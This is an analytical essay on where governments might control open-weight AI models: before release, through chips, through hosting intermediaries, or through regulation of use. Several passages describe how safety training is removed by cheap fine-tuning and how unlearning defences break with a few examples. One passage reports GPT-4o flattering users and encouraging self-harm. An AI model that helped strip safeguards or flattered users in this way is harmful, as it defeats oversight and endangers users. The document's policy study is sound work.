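# Regulatory chokepoints for technologies that spread as files: printed guns, hobby drones, chemical precursors and open AI models

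## What a chokepoint is and why copied files have few

A regulatory chokepoint is a step that many users of a technology must pass through and that a few identifiable parties control. Governments look for these steps because supervising a handful of plants or companies is far easier than supervising everyone who might misuse what they supply. Enriched uranium is the standard example. The basic physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades, but the material is still hard to get. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share to the roughly 90% a bomb needs takes long cascades of centrifuges, which few states own and international inspectors visit.

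Other dangerous technologies spread as files. A file costs almost nothing to copy, each copy works as well as the original, and anyone who has one can pass it on without asking the publisher. Open-weight AI models, which anyone may download, are the latest case. A government that wants to limit misuse of these technologies has to control a step other than copying, either before the file gets out or among its complements. Complements are the other things a user needs before a file can do harm, such as a printer, a chemical or a graphics chip.

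Regulators have already faced versions of this problem with three older technologies. A printed gun begins as a design file, which a consumer 3D printer turns into the main parts of a firearm, usually with no serial number and no licensed dealer. Hobby drones come mostly from a few large manufacturers whose software can stop a flight near an airport, but enthusiasts can also build their own from parts and install free flight software. Chemical precursors, such as fertilisers and solvents, have ordinary uses but can also be used to make explosives, drugs or poisons, and the recipes circulate as text.

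### Five tests of a good chokepoint

Not every narrow step is worth controlling. A good chokepoint meets five tests:

1. People who intend harm need it. If they can skip the step, control burdens only everyone else.
2. Few parties control it, and a regulator can find them.
3. Those parties can observe its use.
4. They can tell harmful use from ordinary use. Reactor fuel typically contains 3 to 5% of the fissile isotope and weapons material about 90%, a difference that instruments can measure. A bag of fertiliser looks the same whoever buys it.
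5. Substitutes are costly. The main alternative to enriched uranium is plutonium, which takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

Uranium does well on all five criteria. A published file meets only the first, because someone who wants to run a particular model needs its weights. It fails the other four because everyone with a copy can supply others, copying leaves no trace with the publisher, a student and a criminal can use the same file, and another copy costs almost nothing.

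### An illustrative measure

A simple measure ties the tests together. Let *s* be the share of misuse that passes through the point, *d* the share of that misuse which the controlling party catches, and *r* the displacement, meaning the share of blocked users who reach the same end by another route. Then:

share of misuse prevented = *s* × *d* × (1 − *r*)

The first test concerns *s*, the next three mainly concern *d*, and the last concerns *r*. The measure is illustrative, and the numbers that follow do not come from a data set.

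If *s* = 0.9, *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, then 90 of every 100 attempts at misuse pass through the chokepoint, and the controlling party blocks 45 of them. Of those 45, 27 succeed by another route. The control therefore prevents only 18 of the 100 attempts, even though the controlling party could truthfully report 45 blocks.

Because the terms multiply, the result cannot exceed the smallest of them, here 1 − *r* = 0.4. Forcing every attempt through the point (*s* = 1) would raise the result only to 0.20, perfect detection would raise it to 0.36, and ending displacement, with detection still at one half, would raise it to 0.45. Displacement matters most in this example, but the controlling party usually has the least influence over it because it depends on what alternatives are available. If *r* were 0.95, as it might be if another site hosts an identical file, even perfect detection would prevent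 less than 5% of misuse.

The measure treats *r* as fixed, but a stricter check may drive careful people elsewhere before they reach it, which lowers *s* as well. It also averages over people who differ greatly, from a bored teenager who may give up at the first refusal to a well-funded group that probably won't. It doesn't count delay as a benefit, and it leaves out the burden on ordinary users whom a check turns away.

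### From training to harm

An AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it without anyone else's permission. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of new data. It costs far less than the original training and can add a skill or remove a behaviour, including the refusal of dangerous requests. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4, for instance, shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size so that it fits on smaller hardware, often with some loss of quality.

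The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights. This alone does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. Some makers choose intermediate arrangements, such as restricting a release to approved applicants. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point when the public can download the weights, because the developer can then no longer update, monitor or withdraw the model.

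An open model passes through seven steps on the way to a harmful use.

| Step | Who controls it | What they can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, and the suppliers of its chips and data centres | Leave hazardous material out of the training data |
| Release | The developer | Test, delay, withhold, or attach a licence |
| Download | Sites that host model files | Remove a file or ask who wants it |
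| Alteration | Whoever holds a copy | Fine-tune, quantise, rename, pass on |
| Running the model | The user, or a cloud or hosting company | A company can check customers and watch for misuse |
| Payment | Banks, card networks, payment firms, app stores | Refuse a seller or a customer |
| The harmful act | The user, sellers of any complement, and defenders of the target | Refuse a sale, repair a weakness, investigate |

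Developers have used their control over release inconsistently. OpenAI eventually published the weights of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and then published gpt-oss in 2025, while Meta went from the open Llama to the closed Muse Spark. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, recounts these reversals and reports that 51% of the 96 models the firm tracks are open in some fashion. It also describes a growing delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights, typically 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers and often a hundred days or more for American ones, if they publish at all. Developers delay mostly for commercial reasons, but the delay gives outsiders time to test a model while its maker can still hold back the weights. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, did this with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when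 the model was already available as a service and its weights were due within eleven days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the newest closed models at cyber tasks.

After publishing a model, a developer has only legal control over it, and that control is weak. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing model files. They found that 61.4% carried permissive licences, which leave little room for limits on use, and only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy. Even where such a policy is legally binding, the developer often has no practical way to detect a breach.

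Download sites are busy, but they make limited chokepoints because a user needs to download a file only once and can use someone else's copy instead. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any sign of its origin. They also put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

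Control over running a model depends heavily on its size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which RedMonk judges impractical to run locally, so most of its users will need a hosting company. Some of these companies are very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes). Smaller models run on a user's own machine, without a hosting company.

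Companies that use open AI models pay for the hardware, not for the model. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one version powers an assistant that helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. A payment firm could see the bill for rented servers, but the bill would not necessarily show which model ran on them.

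The last step varies most from one harm to another. A would-be poisoner with an excellent model still has to obtain chemicals, while someone attacking computer networks may need little beyond the model and some money. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the research group's findings, includes a test from October 2026 in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

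### How widely people use open models, and how far the models trail

By late 2026 open models were in mainstream commercial use. In August they processed 56% of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that gives software developers access to many models, their first majority there (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models that month on OpenRouter, a similar service, had open weights. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, although open models reached finished products less often.

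Marketplace figures probably overstate the open share, since a company that buys only from OpenAI or Anthropic has little reason to use a marketplace. They also miss much of the use of open models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. That is 30 trillion a day, less than Fireworks alone was processing in August, and neither count includes models run on private machines. Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard of such data, calls all the available measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). A regulator would therefore find *s* hard to estimate, because nobody knows how much use bypasses the visible services.

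The best open models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, based on how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this method, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May.

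Other tests give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier this spring, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Estimates differ partly because the tests use different questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

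For misuse, the lag in particular skills matters more than the overall lag, and estimates disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking than they are overall. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in hacking than Epoch AI had found overall. CAISI found a narrower gap in cyber for GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, which matched a closed model six months older in general ability and one four months older in cyber ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed the same model 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

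These figures all compare open models with publicly available closed ones, but laboratories also hold stronger models privately. Even so, withholding a model delays the spread of its capabilities for only a limited time. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding from September 2026 that the newest open model from Zhipu, the company behind the GLM series, could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer has a commercial interest in that comparison, but five months is well within the range that the independent testers found.

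## The case for control before the weights are released

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it holds every copy, and a regulator knows where to find them. Afterwards, anyone who downloaded the weights has a copy, and each later chokepoint covers only part of the model's use. Advocates of early control therefore see release as the last step at which a single decision covers everyone. In the measure above, a developer that withholds its weights brings both *s* and *d* close to 1 for that file, because nobody can run weights they cannot get. The share of misuse prevented is then roughly 1 − *r*, so it depends almost entirely on how many of the people refused would find an equally good model elsewhere.

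### What a developer loses on publication

A company that serves its model over the internet keeps several controls over it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that it loses all of them for each copy that someone downloads:

- Monitoring. The company can log requests and look for patterns of abuse. A model on a private machine sends nothing back.
- Rate limits. The company can cap how much one customer asks for. A downloaded model runs as fast as its owner's hardware allows.
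- Patches. The company can correct a fault for all its customers at once. The owner of a copy can ignore the corrected version, and someone who wants the fault will.
- Bans. The company can close an abusive customer's account, but nobody needs an account to run a file.
- Recall. The company can switch a hosted model off.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues note that the company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published. It could only have released a better version alongside the faulty one. The same researchers report that altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

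A developer that releases a model's weights loses control of them permanently, because a recall would have to reach every holder. Nobody has a list of holders, and a single missed copy is enough to replace all the others. Waiting therefore has value even to someone who thinks release is probably safe. A developer that waits and learns nothing alarming can still release the model some months later, but one that learns something alarming after release has no remedy.

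The argument from irreversibility also needs the premise that the worst misuse of a particular model would be severe. Printing a chemistry textbook is irreversible too, but few people want to require a licence for it. Because the argument depends on severity, most proposals would restrict only the most capable models.

### Closing only the top tier

Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Models for learning, which are small and deliberately limited, would have open weights. Models for research and business would be open at the lower end, but users of those at the upper end would have to register and prove their identity. Models at or near the frontier would not be available for public download. Vetted organisations would use them through a hosted service that records use and can cut off access. Each model would be placed in the highest tier indicated by any of four factors: its capability, how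 independently it acts, how much damage it could do in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. An independent body would set the criteria.

The proposal would restrict more models than it first appears to. On its scale of independence, a system that works for extended periods with delegated authority already counts towards the top tier, and many coding agents now work that way. The threshold "at or near the frontier" also moves as the best models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months behind the best closed model, would surely count as near the frontier, so the rule would probably have kept today's leading open models closed.

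Some publishers of open models accept part of this reasoning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. They sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or gradual release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. They also argue that the risk threshold should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because a hosted service has other safeguards that can reduce some of the risk. For the same reason, they want developers to judge a model by the most dangerous version a skilled and well-funded team could make from it, not by its behaviour as released.

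It matters somewhat that a company that publishes its best weights has endorsed a red zone. But the developer still does most of the sorting, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release delays publishing the weights, which can't be undone. A developer might first give a model to outside testers, then offer it to paying customers through a hosted service, and only later publish the weights. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

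Staging allows time for testing and gives defenders a chance to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The benefit depends on how long the stages last and whether bad results can stop the release. Moonshot's hosted stage for Kimi K3 lasted eleven days. GLM-5.3 went through a more careful process, yet two months later it produced the Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's test.

Giving approved applicants the weights is riskier than giving them hosted access. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved applicants in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download.

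### What developers can build into the weights

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights and teaches the model not to share it, so further training can make the model share it again.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the best-known test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on data without material related to biological weapons. To find that material, they searched for listed technical terms and used a small language model to classify the matching documents. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much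 of this fine-tuning as models protected by existing post-training methods, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

These are good results, but several things limit what they show about the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filtering. The attackers also used only 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the original training data, and a well-funded group could use more. The most serious gap is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it receives from elsewhere, for instance through a search tool, and AI agents now search routinely.

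Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. OpenAI researchers found that the filtering they tested on gpt-oss did not work. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little about general tendencies, such as toxicity, or about very narrow topics. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

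Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make safeguards hard to remove from a model that has already learned the dangerous material, has done much worse. Tse and colleagues reported in a November 2026 review that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods. Researchers used as few as ten training examples to break leading techniques for making a model "unlearn" a subject, and none of the examples were about that subject. Such defences have also looked more durable in tests than they are. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of it.

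Removing a model's safeguards is currently cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model, for under $200 of computing. The House committees' figure for a leading Chinese model in 2026 was higher, at a few thousand dollars, but a small criminal group could still afford that. Most users don't have to pay it, because one person can remove the safeguards and share the result. If a version that cost $3,000 to make is downloaded 1,000 times, the cost is $3 per download. People have already published thousands of open text models altered to remove their safeguards.

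A newer approach would train selected capabilities into separate parts of the model and leave those parts out of the published file. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. Filtering the training data is so far the only built-in protection with good evidence that it survives serious tampering, and that evidence comes mainly from biology.

### What the law requires before release

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. All these duties still apply if the model is released under an open licence, although such a licence exempts smaller models from much of the documentation. Developers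 who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also promise not to go ahead with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable.

The Act is weaker after publication. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses, but this doesn't remove copies already on private machines. Someone who alters an open model takes on the developer's duties only if the change is large, which the Commission roughly defines as using more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

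California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law counts publishing weights as deployment and makes no exception for open models, but it gives the state no power to stop a release. In both California and Europe, developers must test or disclose, but the decision to publish is still largely theirs.

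### The developer who publishes anyway

The main objection to relying on control before release is that nearly every developer has to hold back. Suppose ten developers can each train a model of a certain ability, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one probably will. To bring the risk of publication down to about 10%, each developer's chance of publishing would have to fall to 1%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. When any one party can act for all, the decision tends to fall to whoever is most optimistic about the consequences, and that party may have misjudged them.

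Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that independent measures placed the model within one generation of the leading American ones. Anyone turned away by American companies could now get a model nearly as good, however carefully those companies guarded their own. Publishing also seems to have helped Moonshot financially. Its income from its hosted service has reportedly tripled since the release, and the model's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. This apparent financial incentive to publish makes voluntary restraint harder to secure.

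A holdout undermines filtering as well. Someone who wants the missing knowledge will choose a model whose developer left it in.

The objection is strong against keeping a capability out of circulation for good, but weaker against delaying its spread, because a model that is "nearly as good" is still less capable. Kimi K3's weaker results in the British and American cyber tests suggest that the companies that held back did keep some capability from attackers for a while. Defenders can use those months to repair weaknesses, if they know what is coming.

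The objection also depends on nobody being able to bind the holdout. Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, and most of those are in the United States or China, so those two governments could regulate most of them. The US government has so far focused mainly on limiting the use and hosting of Chinese models, which takes effect only after release, but the Chinese government could act before release.

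### Beijing's draft export controls

Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters had to start registering certain transfers that day, while the rest of the draft was open for comment until 15 November. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster, which said the controls would cover large models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, have more than 2 trillion weights, or rank in the global top ten for capability. A new model the size of Kimi K3 would exceed the threshold for weights, but Kimi K3 itself would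 be exempt because the draft excludes technology that is already public.

As drafted, the controls would hold back few open models. The commerce ministry says open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as a company files, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. The account that gave the thresholds says DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and may publish and license their models abroad. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. It is unclear how either rule would apply to a general model that is good at both.

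The draft gives Beijing a point at which it can block a release. Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that the draft's message is that the government is allowing models to be released but could stop. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not decided whether it will. Xi Jinping's speech in July encouraged open source but put equal weight on security and control.

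A serious restriction would also hurt China. If a company posts a model's weights for the whole country, one person with a copy can send them abroad. To keep the model from foreigners, the government would have to stop its publication at home as well, and Chinese companies and universities would lose access to the weights too.

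## The case for control of what users of the weights still need

Some advocates of regulation accept that weights will get out, through publication or theft, and focus on what happens afterwards. A downloaded file does nothing until someone runs it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish available models from ones people can use, and argue that the debate over open models has paid too little attention to the difference.

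To use a model, people need hardware with enough memory to hold it, the skill to set it up, and usually an interface for typing requests. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips even at reduced precision. Those chips alone cost about $200,000 in early 2025. People who can't afford them can rent chips from a cloud provider or pay a hosting company by the token, but either way they become that company's customers.

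The argument is strongest where misuse requires a large model or a great many copies of a small one, because small models run on a personal computer.

In terms of the earlier measure, these advocates give up on controlling the file and look for a complement with a high *s*. They disagree about whether to control chips or rely on the companies that distribute, adapt and host models.

### Computing power as a point of control

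Most arguments for control through hardware draw on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms can spread as files, but chips are physical objects, and the paper lists four properties that make them easier to govern.

Computing power can be detected. In 2024 an AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of specialised chips and drew as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes, which made it hard to hide. Computing power can also be withheld, because two people can't use the same capacity at once and whoever has the chip can disconnect everyone else. It can be counted, since an inspector can tally chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Few firms supply it. The Dutch company ASML is the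 only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre chip design in 2024.

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who is building large models, to steer capacity towards useful work such as defence, and to enforce rules by cutting off those who break them. They also describe chips that stop working unless a regulator renews a digital licence, and training runs that begin only when several parties sign off, though they call such mechanisms speculative. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so controls on them could leave almost all ordinary computing alone.

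However, they made this case mainly about training, and it is weaker when applied to someone running a model that others have trained. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, by their rough estimate, and a compressed copy needs fewer. They concede that controlling computing power will be less effective against small deployments, "especially when model weights are readily available". They would also exempt consumer hardware, partly to protect privacy.

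In their comparison with uranium, training corresponds to enrichment, so someone who downloads published weights already has the product of the slow and expensive step. For open models, hardware control therefore mostly limits scale. It could hinder a criminal group that wants to run ten thousand copies of a model at once, but it would hardly affect a person who wants a few answers.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that controlling computing power may do more to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it. They want society to use that delay, and the large computers that governments can supervise, to build defences.

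### The open-weight paradox

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) applies the hardware argument to open models. The paradox is that closing the weights can make misuse harder to see. If a government restricts open models and offers no alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools or to foreign services outside Western regulation, where hardly anyone can audit what they do. A monitored cloud service with subsidised access would keep more users in view, but Gomes prefers to leave the weights open and have the chips enforce a few rules.

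Part of the argument is that closing the weights would be unfair to countries that cannot build their own models. By a 2024 count that Gomes cites, only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the chips that AI needs. Most countries cannot train an advanced model, so open models are among the few they can adapt and run under their own control. Without open models, they would depend even more on foreign companies.

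Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from closed models as well as open ones. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by paying OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune it on ten examples. The result only partly weakens the case for keeping models closed, because a company that sells fine-tuning can screen the examples and close the customer's account.

The claim about visibility also needs care. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whose organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows that some people evade bans, but it covered office workers, most of whom presumably wanted help with their jobs. A restriction that drove thousands of harmless users out of sight and stopped a few dangerous ones could still reduce harm. The effect on misuse depends on displacement among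 people who intend harm, which the survey did not measure.

To put control in the hardware, Gomes would use designs such as FlexHEG, in which a tamper-proof casing encloses an AI chip and a second processor that checks whether the chip's work follows the rules. The owner could then prove compliance without revealing the model or its data. Gomes proposes three rules to begin with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
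2. The most capable models run only as approved instances, which the hardware prevents anyone from cloning.
3. Chips report to an authority at regular intervals and lose some of their abilities if they miss a deadline.

An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would oversee the system. The IAEA tracks nuclear material through routine inspections, which vary in frequency with the type of plant and the amount of material it holds, and can start special inspections when it lacks the information it needs. The AI body would review chips' records on a schedule and investigate further when an operator's computing didn't match what it had declared. An operator that broke the rules would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring. If the violations continued, the operator would lose its certification and might eventually face export controls from member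 states. To prevent abuse, Gomes would require several parties to authorise any shutdown, open the records to independent audit, and let the powers lapse unless members renewed them.

None of the three rules works well against the misuse of open models. Recording training runs doesn't address misuse by someone who downloads a finished model. Tying a model to approved instances conflicts with publishing it, because anyone can copy the file and run it on a chip that doesn't enforce the rule. The regular reports would come only from chips with the new controls.

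Gomes admits that older chips without such controls would stay in use for years, and compares the transition to the phasing out of leaded petrol. The comparison is weak because pollution adds up across cars, so old cars do less of the damage as they become rarer. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had the controls, old chips would make up only an eighth of the stock after three years, but there would be as many of them as before, apart from those that had worn out. A group with eight old chips could still run the same model. Chips would also be harder for inspectors to trace than nuclear material because, as Sastry and colleagues note, they give off no radiation for a border scanner to detect.

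### Companies between the file and the user

Other advocates would work through the companies that handle a model after its release. The best-known description of these companies is Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024. It names four groups. Providers train and release a model, adapters fine-tune it, hosting services distribute it or run it for others, and application developers build products on it.

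Partnership on AI assigns 15 safety measures to these groups, using nonconsensual sexual images as an example. A provider can screen such images out of the training data, and an adapter can add filters. A hosting service can remove models tailored to make them, an application developer can let users report the images, and social media platforms can limit their spread. Each measure is easy to evade alone, so the case for this approach depends on how well the measures work together.

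A hosting service that runs a model has much the same controls as the maker of a closed model, but one that only distributes the file can do little more than take a harmful model down or make it harder to find. Partnership on AI notes that penalties rely on user logins, so they work better against people who upload models than against those who download them. A site could review models before they go up, but doing so might make it a publisher instead of a neutral host.

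Tse and colleagues reach a similar position from the developer's perspective. They argue that after an open release, monitoring and know-your-customer checks (verifying who customers are before serving them) shift from the developer to download sites and the companies that deploy the model, which they call "the main remaining levers".

It is unclear which rules these companies would enforce. Chae and colleagues found that most popular open models come without an acceptable use policy. Even a developer that has a policy may not attach it to its models. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, which made up nearly a fifth of the 500 models surveyed, but doesn't mention it in the models' documentation or licences. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered version of a model. A government that wanted download sites and hosting companies to act consistently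 would probably have to write the rules itself.

### An older theory of internet regulation

The idea of governing through such companies is older than modern AI. *Who Controls the Internet* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) describes how national governments repeatedly managed to regulate the internet, which many people in the 1990s thought impossible because a website could serve a country from anywhere. The book's main argument, according to a review by Movius (2007), is that governments keep control by putting pressure on local intermediaries, the companies that stand between users and a technology. Governments can put pressure on an internet provider or payment firm because it has staff and assets in the country, even when a foreign publisher is out of reach.

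In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, an essay on Goldsmith and Wu's book, points out that the court could order this only because the necessary technology already existed. The essay also repeats the book's more general claim that governments become better able to regulate the internet as its technology matures.

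Tusikov's *Chokepoints* describes a less public kind of pressure. American lawmakers withdrew the Stop Online Piracy Act after mass protests in 2012, but a small group of large companies put much of it into practice anyway, through secret informal agreements that governments tacitly backed. Payment firms were especially powerful partners. According to *Revenue Chokepoints*, a chapter on these agreements, Visa, MasterCard and PayPal control so much of the market that a website they drop may struggle to replace them.

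Tusikov treats this history as a warning, because the companies took on the work of regulators without democratic accountability. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a payments agreement that was voluntary and not a contract, so no court would ever rule on what it meant. A formal request for the government's records of the negotiations produced no documents. If a download site or cloud company wrongly refused a researcher under a similar arrangement, the researcher might have nowhere to appeal.

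The theory also fits private users of model weights poorly. A shop selling counterfeit handbags needs steady customers and payments, so it deals with intermediaries every day. So does someone selling an app that makes fake nude images with an open model. But a person who runs a downloaded model privately doesn't need an audience or income from it, and may never deal with an intermediary again.

### Where the two approaches disagree

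Advocates of hardware control worry that the customers of a strict hosting company will move to one in a country with looser rules. Controls built into a chip stay with it in any country. Supporters of regulating intermediaries can reply that hosting companies already exist, while most chips with such controls have yet to be built.

They also differ over what a regulator needs to know. A chip can measure how much computing a job takes, but designing a vaccine and designing a toxin might take the same amount. A hosting company can read the request itself, which makes it better at telling harmful use from ordinary use but also a greater threat to its customers' privacy.

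Cloud companies matter to both approaches because they own large numbers of chips and know who rents them. Sastry and colleagues also favour customer checks at these companies, but only for very large jobs. They discuss a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and renting that much computing would have cost at least $100 million in 2024. Almost nobody who misuses an open model would rent that much, so a check aimed at misuse would need a far lower threshold and would cover many more ordinary customers.

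Hardware control works only if dangerous uses need more computing power than people can get from consumer machines and older chips, and continue to need it as models become more efficient. Chip manufacturers and rival governments must also agree to install the controls. Control through intermediaries works only if people who intend harm keep using the intermediary companies even though they could run a model themselves. The companies must also be able to recognise these people, and those they refuse must find it hard to go elsewhere. Partnership on AI acknowledges that it is unclear how far users prefer cloud versions of open models to local ones.

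## The case for regulating use and strengthening defences instead

Many people who take the misuse of open models seriously still oppose restricting the files or the chips that run them. They expect such controls to burden many harmless users while determined attackers find another route, which means a high *r* in the earlier measure. They would rather punish harmful use, put duties on the companies that build products with the models, and make likely targets harder to attack.

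### What restriction would cost

A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can study the weights and repeat an experiment years later on the same model, whereas makers of closed models regularly retire old versions. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes these benefits and adds that open models let people outside a few companies decide what a model should refuse, and that a variety of models makes it less likely that one flaw will affect many products at once. But some research also needs the training data, which developers rarely publish, and open models probably do little to reduce concentration among chip makers.

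Open models are also cheap. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, cited lower costs when it urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). In August the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

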